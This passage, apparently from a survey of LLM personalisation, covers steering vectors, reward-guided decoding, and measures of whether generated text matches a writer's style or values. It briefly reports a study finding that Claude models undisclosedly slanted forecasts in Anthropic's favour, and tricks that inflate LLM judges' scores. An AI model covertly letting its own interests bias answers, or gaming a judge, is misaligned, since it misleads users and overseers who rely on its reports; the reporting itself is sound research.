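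People also notice the decline when steering is too strong. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a model towards six emotions and had 190 people rate the texts. A strength of about 0.15 made most of the emotions stronger and kept the text comprehensible. Perceived joy rose to 4.63 out of 7 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83 at 0.35. The researchers left out higher strengths because these often produced badly incoherent text. Their numbers don't transfer to StyleVector because they steered every layer, while StyleVector steers only one.

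*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found an average coherence score of 49 for steered text and about 88 for prompted text across a range of traits and personas. Standard tests may miss this loss of coherence. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), falling scores for knowledge and fluency did not predict when the text would stop making sense.

Steering also works better for some style preferences than for others. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 writing preferences on two models. Formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme and conditional sentences were among the hardest. The researchers made the vectors from answers to general questions, and many worked less well when the model wrote a summary or an email.

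Adding a second steering vector cut the average expression of the two traits by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested traits overall. A developer who wanted emails that were short, blunt, formal and free of exclamation marks would probably do better to list those four requirements in the prompt. StyleVector avoids this problem by representing all of a user's habits with one vector, but this makes it impossible to strengthen one habit without the others.

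The best steering strength also varies between requests, so A3S searches for it each time. It raises the strength until the text starts to repeat itself or fails to end, then lowers it. In one test, this matched the best style score of any fixed strength and preserved more of the meaning, but it required extra computation for each request.

### Changing the choice of the next token

In reward-guided decoding, a system adjusts the model's probabilities for each possible next token instead of its activations. Decoding is the process of choosing tokens, and a reward is a score for how well a text suits the user. CARD, described above, and *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) also correct token scores, but they have to learn the correction in training. The second favours tokens that are more likely with the user's adapter than without it.

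Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, avoid training. Their method starts from a standard objective, to earn as much reward as possible without straying far from the original model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}})$$

Here π is the personalised model's probability distribution over texts and r is the reward. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. A larger β penalises departures from the original model more heavily.

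Drift gets its reward from a second, smaller model, which it prompts twice, once as "an AI assistant" and once as, say, "a concise AI assistant". A token that becomes more likely with the second prompt counts as concise. For each token w, Drift multiplies the main model's probability by the ratio between the two, raised to a power:

$$\tilde{\pi}(w) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(w) \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(w)}{\pi_{\text{plain}}(w)}\right)^{p_i/\beta}$$

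The weight $p_i$ measures how much the user values attribute i, and is negative if the user dislikes it. Drift calculates the weight from a few dozen pairs of answers in which the user preferred one to the other. One person who used chatbots to learn a language turned out to favour concise answers and dislike proverbs and old-fashioned answers.

Suppose the vet prefers concise answers and asks whether she can give two drugs together. For simplicity, "concise" is the only attribute, with a weight of 1, and the answer can begin with one of three tokens: "Great" (as in "Great question!"), "It" ("It depends on the dose") or "No". The concise prompt makes "Great" four times less likely, leaves "It" unchanged and makes "No" four times more likely. With β = 1, the products are 0.60 × ¼ = 0.15, 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 and 0.10 × 4 = 0.40. Dividing each by their sum, 0.85, gives the new probabilities:

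| | "Great" | "It" | "No" | KL divergence from original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.14 |
| β = 1 | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.155 | 0.826 | 1.57 |

At β = 2, the answer is less likely to open with a compliment. At β = 0.5, it will probably begin with "No", although "It depends" was three times as likely under the original model. A preference about style has changed the medical advice, because "No" is shorter than "It depends" but also a different answer.

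Kim and colleagues tested Drift mainly on invented users. Given 100 preference pairs per user, Drift produced answers that judges preferred to the unpersonalised model's 61% to 63% of the time, compared with at most 56% for the other methods. Drift stores only a few weights per user, but the small model must make an extra calculation for every attribute at every token. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens. Drift more than doubled the average uncertainty about the next token, which makes a poor choice more likely.

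### PrefReward

*PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Drift's list of 41 style labels, such as formal, concise and vivid. It has the model write ten complete drafts without steering the choice of each token, then picks the draft whose style profile is closest to the user's.

To build the profiles, the software retrieves ten of the user's past texts. At each token of a text, it looks up how likely the model would be to write each of the 41 labels next, and scales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. Averaging over the text gives one row of 41 numbers. The ten rows form the user's preference matrix, and their average, $\bar{p}_u$, is the user's profile. Each draft gets a profile, $p_y$, in the same way and earns the reward

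$$R(y) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_y \,\|\, \bar{p}_u)$$

Here the KL divergence keeps the draft close to the user's profile, rather than to the original model as in Drift. The drafts stay close to the original model anyway, because that model wrote all of them.

With three labels, the vet's profile might be 0.7 concise, 0.1 warm and 0.2 formal. A draft with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.05, while one with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.82, so the software would send the first. If all ten drafts were warm and wordy, the software could only choose the one closest to the profile.

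The labels are easy to read, but their scores may not measure style. The formula uses the probability that the word "formal" would come next, rather than the model's judgement of the text. That probability might be higher in a review of a formal dress, even if the reviewer writes casually.

Wu and colleagues tested PrefReward on LongLaMP's reviews. With Llama 2 7B, its ROUGE-1 was 0.316, compared with 0.314 without personalisation and 0.302 with the better of two retrieval methods. With a smaller model trained on the task, its ROUGE-1 was 0.339, compared with 0.260 without personalisation and 0.328 with the better retrieval method. The paper doesn't compare PrefReward with choosing one of the ten drafts at random, which would show how much the matrix contributes. The system must write ten drafts for each request instead of one, though it can prepare the user's profile in advance.

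## Measuring whether the text matches the writer's style

Most comparisons of personalisation methods use ROUGE, which measures word overlap, so a draft with the right facts can score well even if it's in the wrong voice. To tell whether a draft would pass for the vet's own, researchers need a measure of how she writes that isn't affected by what she writes about. No existing measure fully separates the two, and different measures can rank the same methods differently.

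### Shared words and function words

Word overlap is more useful for detecting copying. Tran and colleagues computed ROUGE between each steered text and the sample whose style it was imitating, and treated a low score as good. A high score is good when a draft is compared with the email the vet would have written, but bad when it comes from copying phrases such as "Try Priya" from an old email.

An older approach counts function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "but" and "of". People choose these with little thought and need them whatever the subject, so their frequencies depend less on topic than the frequencies of nouns do. To compare two texts, software lists how often each word occurs in each text and computes the cosine similarity of the lists, a and b:

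$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the words occur in the same proportions. Suppose that in every 100 words the vet uses "I" nine times, "the" three times and "and" once, while a draft uses them eight, four and five times. The similarity is 89 / √(91 × 105) = 0.91. The draft uses "and" five times as often as she does, but the score is still high because the most common words affect it most.

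Counting a feature also doesn't show how a writer uses it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He used semicolons because he had noticed that she often did, but forensic linguists saw that his had a different grammatical function from hers.

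### Attribution and verification

Authorship attribution picks the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates. Authorship verification decides whether two texts have the same author. Both come from forensic linguistics and can test imitation. If a verification program accepts the draft as the vet's, the draft has at least some of the features that identify her.

LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is a widely used verification model trained on millions of Reddit posts. Training moves the embeddings of texts by the same person closer together and those of texts by different people further apart. Researchers then compute the cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings and count the texts as having the same author if it exceeds a set threshold.

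Forensic work usually reports the strength of the evidence instead of a yes or no. The likelihood ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{same author})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{different authors})}$$

A ratio of 10 means that the score is ten times as likely if one person wrote both texts as if two different people did. Zeng and Nini used the logarithm of this ratio, so an imitation with a positive value has passed as the writer's own work.

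Verification needs a fair amount of text. When LUAR compared single blog posts averaging about 200 words, it scored a same-author pair higher than a different-author pair 76% of the time. With five posts on each side of the pair, that rose to 96%. A single 20-word email from the vet would give it very little text to compare.

### News, emails, forums and blogs

In the largest of these imitation tests, *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang and colleagues had each language model write more than 40,000 texts in the styles of 400 people. The models worked from five writing samples and a summary of the original text. For comparison, some also wrote from the summary alone.

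The researchers trained attribution and verification models on other texts by the same people. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Verification is how often the verification model judged the imitation and the original to be by the same person. Attribution is how often the attribution model ranked the right person among the five most likely authors, out of 50 to 150 candidates.

| Genre | Verification: no samples | Verification: five samples | Attribution: no samples | Attribution: five samples | Attribution: real texts |
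|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News | 94% | 97% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 86% | 96% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 66% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 10% | 21% | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The other five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, showed the same pattern. With five samples, verification was 95% to 97% for news and 96% to 97% for emails, but only 50% to 65% for forum posts and 17% to 21% for blogs. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured, formal genres but do poorly in informal ones.

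The results for news can't show much about style, though. Gemini scored 94% without any samples of the journalist's writing, and adding samples raised the score by only three or four points. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, so the summary alone may have been enough to identify them. The program also compares each imitation with an original that covers the same content, which may bias it towards "same author" in any genre.

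The two measures also give different results for which genres are harder to imitate. Gemini imitated forum posts three times as successfully as blogs when scored by verification, but it did better on blogs when scored by attribution. The gain from adding samples is more informative than either score alone, because the summary is the same with and without them. By this comparison, the samples clearly helped with emails and blogs, but the imitations were still much harder to attribute correctly than the real texts.

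A third measure used explicit features, such as word categories and grammatical patterns, to calculate how far a text fell from the author's usual range. Texts that the models wrote from samples of the author's writing came closer to that range than texts written without samples, and the author's real texts came closest. The researchers also ran GPTZero, a detector of machine-written text, which classed 54% of Gemini's email imitations as human and 17% of GPT-4o's. GPTZero may be better at recognising text from GPT models, so this difference isn't good evidence that Gemini imitates people better.

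Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference to any of the four measures. The choice of samples mattered more. When the researchers selected old texts on the same topic as the new one, attribution fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. Systems that search for samples by topic may therefore lower attribution, even though such searches often improve ROUGE.

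Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of a person's range. Another explanation is that random samples bring in words from the author's other subjects, and the attribution program recognises those. The measure based on explicit features supports the second explanation, because it fell only from 72% to 70% for emails and did not change for blogs.

### Newer models and copied sentences

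The models in that test are now old. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models that were available in January 2026. Each model received three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a review of a different kind of product. A simple prompt asked for the same style, and a longer one added advice about rhythm and vocabulary and forbade copying.

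The researchers measured the distance between two texts as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their LUAR embeddings. On real reviews, a threshold of 0.265 best separated pairs written by the same person from pairs written by different people. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the writer's samples was below this threshold.

| Text compared with a person's reviews | Average distance | Accepted as the same author |
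|---|---:|---:|
| Another review by the same person | 0.197 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| A review by someone else | 0.371 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

GPT 5.2 Pro also scored 0%. For every model except Gemini, the reviews were on average at least as far from the imitated person's own reviews as a stranger's would be.

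Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simple prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, or nearly four per review. The longer prompt told it not to copy, but its reviews still contained 690. In one review, Gemini kept a joke about not having thought of a brand sooner and replaced the original product with an "off-brand torture device". Copying raises the LUAR score because the copied sentences are the author's own. An evaluation that uses a similarity score therefore also needs to check how much the output overlaps with the samples.

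However, some repetition is part of a person's style. When each person's reviews were split in half, 58 sentences appeared word for word in both halves, even though the products were different. GPT 5.2 reused only two or three sentences with either prompt. A model that avoids every phrase in the samples may also avoid the stock phrases that make a person's writing recognisable.

People who wrote consistently seemed easier to imitate. The rank correlation between how scattered a person's samples were and how far the imitation fell from them was 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.37 and 0.51 for four of the others. Some of this correlation is expected, because even a perfect imitation would be further, on average, from scattered samples than from tightly grouped ones. An unusual style made no reliable difference. The study used the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, so the models would probably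 do no better with someone like the vet, whose refusals and condolence letters differ widely.

The models' own styles were easy to detect. A program that counted words and word pairs could tell which of six models wrote a text, or whether a person did, 87% of the time. "Great" was a strong sign of a human reviewer. But the list of words most useful for telling the sources apart contains "don't", "I've" and "you're" twice each, probably because some texts have curly apostrophes and others straight ones. If so, part of the difference is typography, which a user could remove with a search and replace.

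Programs other than LUAR also detect current imitations. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one person's emails, text messages or tweets in the style of others, using four kinds of prompt. They tested the results with six verification methods, three of which were based on neural networks. The methods generally rejected the imitations, and some did so more accurately than they rejected real texts by other people. One reason is that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than people do.

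That study used a single older model, and its version of the email archive had no routine greetings, sign-offs or signatures. Removing these would have hidden the vet's greeting, one of the most obvious habits in the vet's writing.

### PersonalBench

A similarity score of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing the typical scores for real texts. *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) provides two reference points, the similarity between posts by the same person and the similarity between posts by different people. The study covers 50 bloggers and 1,000 generated posts, five for each blogger with each of four methods.

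The first method used no personal data. The second put five of the blogger's old posts in the prompt. The third used a style profile that the model had written from up to ten posts, without the posts themselves. The fourth combined the blogger's posts with posts by three other people, whom the model was meant to avoid resembling, and added measurements such as average sentence length.

| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Style traits present | Judged the same author |
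|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model, no personal data | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Model, five old posts | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Model, style profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Model, contrast with other bloggers | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |
| A different human | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |
| The same human | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |

All four methods scored between 0.484 and 0.508 on LUAR, well below the score for texts by two different people. The best method scored only 0.024 higher than no personalisation, whereas texts by the same person scored 0.130 higher than texts by different people.

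Personalisation did have some effect. The generated posts were slightly more similar to their target blogger (0.497) than to other bloggers (0.459). When Sawant compared only generated posts, LUAR rated pairs imitating the same blogger as more similar than pairs imitating different bloggers 92% of the time. However, posts from all four methods covered the same five topics for each blogger, so some of this result may come from subject matter.

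The gap between people's and models' scores is harder to interpret. LUAR was not trained on machine-written text, and the bloggers wrote freely while the model was asked for two or three paragraphs. A person given the same task might also have scored below 0.756. The low scores therefore reflect the model's failure to sound like a particular blogger, its failure to sound like a blogger at all, and perhaps the difference in format.

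Sawant generated the text with a compressed 4-bit version of Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A smaller trial with GLM-4 32B gave scores from 0.417 to 0.576. Neither was a leading model, and the posts date from 1999 to 2004. Gupta and Ishihara's results suggest that leading models had much the same problem in January 2026, but those results also relied on LUAR and would share any bias it has against machine-written text.

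*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (April 2026) is evidently an earlier report of the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a third confirmation. It has the same design, the same judge and the same validation figures for LUAR, and its conference abstract gives the same scores for the same numbers of authors and texts.

Sawant concludes that closing the gap probably requires training. The study didn't test any models trained for this, but the conclusion is plausible because readers have preferred imitations by models fine-tuned on a novelist's books.

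### Prompts that give away the style

PersonalBench also shows that the prompt can easily spoil a test. If a researcher includes the first sentence of a real post to set the topic, the model can copy the blogger's vocabulary, punctuation and tone from that sentence.

Sawant tried this first. When the prompts were first sentences, an LLM judge classified the *unpersonalised* posts as possibly the blogger's 50% of the time. When the prompts were neutral summaries of one or two sentences, the figure fell to 22%.

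The leak also reversed the measured effect of adding five of the blogger's old posts to the prompt. The share of the blogger's style traits that the judge found fell by 8 percentage points when the prompt used first sentences, but rose by 5 points when it used summaries. The unpersonalised model had already picked up so much of the style from the first sentences that real samples seemed to do harm.

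Tests that ask a model to continue a user's own opening, as LongLaMP's email task does, can have the same problem. Summaries help but can't remove every clue, since a person's choice of subject is also a clue.

### Circular judging

In PersonalBench, the style profile clearly did best on one measure. The judge, GLM-4 32B, read ten posts by each blogger and wrote five yes-or-no questions about their style, such as whether the text uses sentence fragments. Posts written from a profile had 54% of these traits, compared with 38% for unpersonalised posts. The profile had no such advantage on LUAR.

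This is because the profile and the questions are made in nearly the same way, by a language model that reads someone's posts and lists what stands out. The generator then follows its list, and the judge checks the text against a similar one. Using different models to write the profile and the questions, as Sawant did, doesn't help much if both models pick out the same features.

The real bloggers' own posts showed only 43% of the traits attributed to them, so the imitation scored higher on this measure than the bloggers' own writing. For example, if the vet's profile lists "no greeting", a model may leave out the greeting every time, even though the vet sometimes writes "Hi".

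The questions weren't stable either. Sawant had the judge extract traits three times for each of ten bloggers and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. The average was 0.22. For comparison, two lists of five traits with two in common would score 0.25. A method's score could therefore rise or fall just because the judge produced different questions.

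Asking the judge directly whether the same person could have written two texts removes the need for the list, but the judge is still inaccurate. It accepted only 30% of pairs that really were by the same person. It also accepted 22% of the unpersonalised posts but 7% of posts by other humans, perhaps because the generated posts covered the same content as the blogger's post they were compared with. The score partly reflects something other than fit, as it does with judges that reward an answer for naming the user's attributes.

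Across the 1,000 posts, the correlation between LUAR similarity and the trait score was 0.01. The function-word measure correlated at 0.03 with LUAR and 0.07 with the traits. The profile again scored highest on function words, but only by 0.761 to 0.741 for no personalisation. Depending on the measure, a researcher could conclude from the same posts that the profile was a success or that the methods did not differ.

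### Comparing texts point by point

If the user's real text is available, a judge can compare it with the draft in smaller pieces. Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *ExPerT*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model divides each text into aspects, the separate points it makes, and quotes the sentences that express each one.
2. For each aspect in one text, it looks for a match in the other, and may find none.
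3. For each match, it decides whether the quoted sentences agree in content and, separately, whether they agree in style, giving a reason each time.
4. Software combines these decisions into a score.

In the version that worked best, a matched aspect earns half a point for content and half for style. If A is the set of aspects in the real text, B the set in the draft, and s the points each aspect earns, then

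$$R = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} s(a) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} s(b) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

R falls when the draft leaves something out, and P falls when it adds something. Suppose the vet's real refusal makes two points, that she is teaching and that she objects to the sponsor. The gushing draft makes both points in the wrong style and also thanks the organisers. Each shared point scores 0.5, so R = 1/2, P = 1/3 and F = 0.4. Scoring content alone would give F = 0.8, and scoring style alone would give F = 0. She could also use the reasons to find the sentences at fault, which she couldn't do with a single similarity score.

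To test ExPerT, Salemi and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of generated texts and asked which text in each pair was closer to the user's real text in content and style. ExPerT agreed with the majority on 74% of pairs, compared with 69% for simpler LLM judges and 50% for ROUGE-L, the rate expected by chance. ROUGE-L would probably do better on an ordinary set, because the researchers chose pairs on which the measures disagreed. ExPerT's lead over the simpler judges is also small, at five pairs out of 100.

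When ExPerT counted only style, its agreement with human judges fell to 62%, compared with 71% for content alone. The judges were assessing closeness to a stranger's text, and may have found content easier to compare than style.

Simple judges have other faults. Gemma 2 27B changed its verdict in 88% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. Adding a sentence that claimed the text was the best possible answer raised the model's score for it by an average of 12.9%. The same addition lowered ExPerT's scores, presumably because ExPerT counted the claim as an extra aspect without a match.

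### How well the measures recognise style

Researchers can also test a measure on texts whose origin they know. Jangra and colleagues assembled 636 cases from eight kinds of writing, including emails, lyrics and scientific abstracts. In each case, they used the measure to pick which of two texts was closer in style to a sample of someone's writing.

The easiest version paired another text by the same person with a text by someone else in a different genre. In the second, both texts were in the same genre. In the third, a model wrote both texts, one of them after seeing a sample of the person's work. Random guessing would be right half the time.

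| Measure | Different author and genre | Different author, same genre | Model with or without a sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96% | 81% | 68% |
| BLEU | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| StyleDistance | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 16% | 26% | 42% |

BLEU counts shared words and short phrases, and StyleDistance compares embeddings trained to represent style. Every measure except Llama, the small judge, did worst on the third task, which most resembles checking a personalised draft. GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU on that task could have been due to chance. Llama did worse than random guessing, so using a small, cheap judge can be worse than using no judge.

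The third task also assumes that giving the model a sample of the person's writing made its text more like theirs. If the imitation failed, the answer marked correct may have been wrong, and the generator caused some of the errors.

Combining several measures gave more reliable results than using one. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) found the same in a much larger study of 32 measures and ten languages. Native speakers rated about 20,000 texts that models had rewritten in someone else's style, and gave them an average of 1.53 out of 4 for style.

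LLM judges correlated best with these ratings. But a measure can rank texts usefully and still use a different scale from the human ratings, so the researchers fitted a regression to convert each measure's score into a predicted human rating, then tested the predictions on new texts. After this calibration, simple comparisons of words or embeddings predicted the style ratings at least as well as the strongest LLM judges. Combinations of measures did about twice as well on style as the best single measure. No measure was best in every language or for every quality.

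A developer could therefore avoid paying for a large judge model, but only after collecting human ratings for the language and kind of text being evaluated. Calibration also fits the measure to what the raters noticed, and they knew the writer no better than the developer does.

### Scoring answers without a model answer

When a model writes an answer *to* the vet, there is no original text of hers to compare it with. *PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores such answers without a reference text. A language model first lists what any good answer to the question should contain. It then reorders the list for the particular user, adds anything missing, and scores the answer against the new list. For the vet's question about two drugs, doses might move to the top and an explanation of sedatives to the bottom.

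The test used 200 multiple-choice questions, each with a user preference that indirectly affected the answer. For example, one user dislikes fish and asks for a Japanese dish. PREF gave the highest score to the right answer 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Models that answered the questions directly, after a reminder to consider the preference, were right 84% to 91% of the time.

PREF was given the preference in every case, so the test shows that a judge can apply known preferences, most of which were presumably about content. It doesn't show that the judge can work out what someone likes, and it doesn't measure whether a text sounds like them.

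Judges can also mistake a good answer for a personal one. *APM* reports that Qwen-3.5-27B's score from a personalisation judge rose from 0.81 to 1.78 when the model was told to "act as if it knows the user well" but given no information about the user.

APM, short for Arbitrary Preference Mapping, removes the benefit of such tricks by deciding at random what each kind of user likes. Each invented user has an attribute that shows in how they write, such as enthusiasm. A hidden table, C, links that attribute to a trait of the answers they prefer, such as persuasiveness. In the next run, enthusiastic users may dislike persuasive answers or care about some other trait. If the vector a_u holds the user's attributes and J_j(y) is the judge's rating of answer y for trait j, the reward is

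$$r = \sum_j (C a_u)_j\, J_j(y)$$

Each entry in C is equally likely to be positive or negative, so general quality and stereotypes about enthusiastic people add nothing to the score on average. Suppose an overly generous judge rates a generic answer 7 for persuasiveness. The answer scores +7 where enthusiastic users like persuasion and −7 where they dislike it, so the judge's generosity cancels out and the average is 0. A system that has worked out the preference can write an answer rated 9 in the first case and 2 in the second, for an average of (9 − 2) / 2 = 3.5.

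Systems learn the current links from 4,000 training users, whose reactions to answers they can query. They then answer 1,000 new users, given two past prompts from each. The main results compare each method's answers with unpersonalised ones, using the ratio of users for whom the personalised answer scored higher to users for whom it scored lower.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---:|---:|
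| Examples from similar users | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

Routing trains a small classifier to predict the preferred trait from the user's prompts, then puts an instruction such as "be persuasive" in the system prompt. Its ratio of 1.79 means it won 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Retrieving similar users barely helped with Qwen and didn't help with Llama. The researchers attribute this to the models' limited ability to interpret the retrieved material rather than to the search itself. A trained embedding in front of the prompt, tested only with Llama, had no effect either.

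When the instruction came from the user's true preference, Qwen won 74% of the time, so the main difficulty was inferring the preference. More evidence helped. With Qwen, routing's ratio rose from 1.52 with one past prompt to 2.21 with four. Routing also needed data from many other users, and its ratio was only 1.23 with 500 training users.

The random links make the test fair but unrealistic. How people write may well be related to what they like to read, so a system could reasonably use one to guess the other and correct the guess later, but APM gives no credit for a good first guess. Its users are also invented, and a language model rewrote their prompts to display the attribute, so an "enthusiastic" user is probably easier to recognise than a real one. The test makes sense for users like the vet, who is curt in her emails but wants long answers about drugs, but we can't tell from random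 links how common such users are.

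## Matching a writer's values and perspective

The vet's calendar shows when she is teaching, and she uses short sentences in nearly every email, but she may give her view of company sponsorship in only one email out of three hundred. Tests of style rarely measure whether a model could have predicted that view, because they usually give the model a summary of what to say, including the writer's opinions.

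Values are what a person cares about across many situations, such as honesty or independence, while a stance is their position on one subject. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with the example of someone who values honesty but still tells a child that Santa Claus is real. To write as the vet, a model has to work out what she values and how she would apply those values to a subject she may never have written about. This matters most for text that goes out under her name. In an answer to her, matching her views could easily become agreeing just to please her.

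### Several reasons behind one refusal

Suppose the only evidence is the sentence "I don't speak at events that pet-food companies pay for." The vet's stance is clear, but her reason isn't. At least three reasons would fit, and they lead to different reactions later:

| Her reason | A drug company pays for a conference | A pet-food company pays for a shelter's kennels |
|---|---|---|
| Vets shouldn't speak for companies whose products they recommend | She declines | She is pleased |
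| Pet-food companies mislead owners | She accepts | She objects |
| Her practice has banned talks for pet-food companies | She accepts | She is pleased |

Bayes' rule shows why the email can't settle the matter. For a reason v and an email e,

$$P(v \mid e) \propto P(e \mid v)\, P(v)$$

An email is evidence for one reason over another only if the first reason makes the email more likely. All three reasons make this refusal about equally likely, so a model that starts by giving them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% should keep those figures after reading it. The model can then predict no better than a coin flip whether she will decline the drug company's invitation.

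A single email accepting a drug company's invitation would rule out the first reason and raise the probabilities of the other two to 60% and 40%, whereas ten more refusals to pet-food companies would hardly help. The model needs examples from varied situations, which ordinary sent mail may not contain.

A model with too little evidence of a writer's values may fall back on its own. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that several leading models let their values bias an answer without mentioning it, even in their written reasoning. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. The test covered forecasts, not text written in the user's name. A similar bias in a draft for the vet would be hard to spot, because the model would express its own opinion in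 her usual short sentences.

### Matching the tone but not the opinion

Training a model to imitate someone's writing can make it worse at predicting their opinions. Wu and colleagues collected 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, book reviews and replies to political blog posts. In most cases, a model received the item and a profile of the person who had responded to it, then wrote the response it predicted from them. An LLM judge scored how well its main points matched those of the real response.

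| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| No further training | 9.5 |
| Trained to imitate the real responses | 6.5 |
| Rewarded for matching the main points | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

The model trained to imitate people picked up their tone well, but its responses were too long and frequently took the opposite side to theirs. One cause is that people can express the same stance in very different words. Someone who dislikes a policy might write "bad idea" one day and, sarcastically, "what a promising start" the next. Imitation training rewards the exact words, so it can train the model to use "bad" more often without it learning what the person is against.

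HumanLM trains on the opinion separately. In some training steps, the model writes only a short description of one aspect of the person's state of mind: a belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating. A judge compares several of these descriptions with the person's real response and rewards the more accurate ones. In other steps, the model writes the whole response. In use, the model reasons through these aspects before it writes.

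The gain carried over to new people. Wu and colleagues had 111 participants write their own response to a Reddit post and compare it with responses from three models. HumanLM's response was the most similar to their own for 41% of participants, against 31% and 28% for the other two models. These participants had first answered open questions, which the researchers used to summarise their values and ways of communicating, so the model didn't have to infer everything from old posts. The score of 13.2 out of 100 is also still low, even allowing for a strict judge.

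*Beyond Profile* also tests style and opinion separately, but trains on far more text by one person. Wang and colleagues built their model, CharacterBot, from Qwen2.5-7B and 638 essays by Lu Xun, a Chinese writer known for his social criticism. Using a form of LoRA, they first trained it on the essays and on versions rewritten in the third person ("Lu Xun discusses..."), which make clear whose opinions they contain. They then trained it to answer multiple-choice questions about his views, answer open questions as him, and rewrite plain sentences in his style.

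| Test | Judge | CharacterBot | Best other model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Multiple-choice questions | Answer key | 0.880 | 0.788 |
| Open questions, content (1–5) | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.214 | 3.214 |
| Open questions, style (1–5) | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.885 | 2.823 |
| Rewriting, style match (0–1) | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.937 | 0.534 |
| Open questions, content (1–5) | Two people | 3.758 | 3.492 |
| Rewriting, style match (0–1) | Two people | 0.917 | 0.616 |

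CharacterBot's large lead came in rewriting, where the researchers supplied the content. When the model had to provide the opinion, DeepSeek-V3 scored it level with GPT-4o, which had no special training on Lu Xun, but the two human raters preferred CharacterBot's content by about a quarter of a point.

Training may still have taught the model Lu Xun's views. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.828 for content, so the essays brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one. GPT-4o's training data probably also included a good deal of writing by and about Lu Xun. On the open questions, training raised Qwen's style score only from 2.818 to 2.885, a smaller gain than for content. Style improved sharply only in rewriting, where the match with Lu Xun rose from 0.456 to 0.937. CharacterBot's uneven lead over other models may therefore reflect the difference between the tasks more than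 a difference between learning style and learning opinions.

The test was also easier than writing about something new. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the essays, and each answer had to come from the essay. One question was why literature in China had not progressed. GPT-4o chose the influence of old-school figures, a sensible guess, while CharacterBot chose the reason in Lu Xun's essay, the lack of a real revolution. Getting this right is useful, but CharacterBot had trained on the essay collections that contained the answers. A question about a subject Lu Xun never discussed would have no answer key, since he is no longer alive to provide one.

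Lu Xun is also about as favourable a case as possible, because he published hundreds of essays to argue for his opinions. The vet writes emails mostly to arrange things, and any opinions in them are incidental.

### Following the value or the surface feature

Most people leave a record of choices, such as picking one draft over another or accepting one suggestion and ignoring the next, rather than essays. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tested whether models learn a person's values from such choices or only the surface features that happen to accompany those values.

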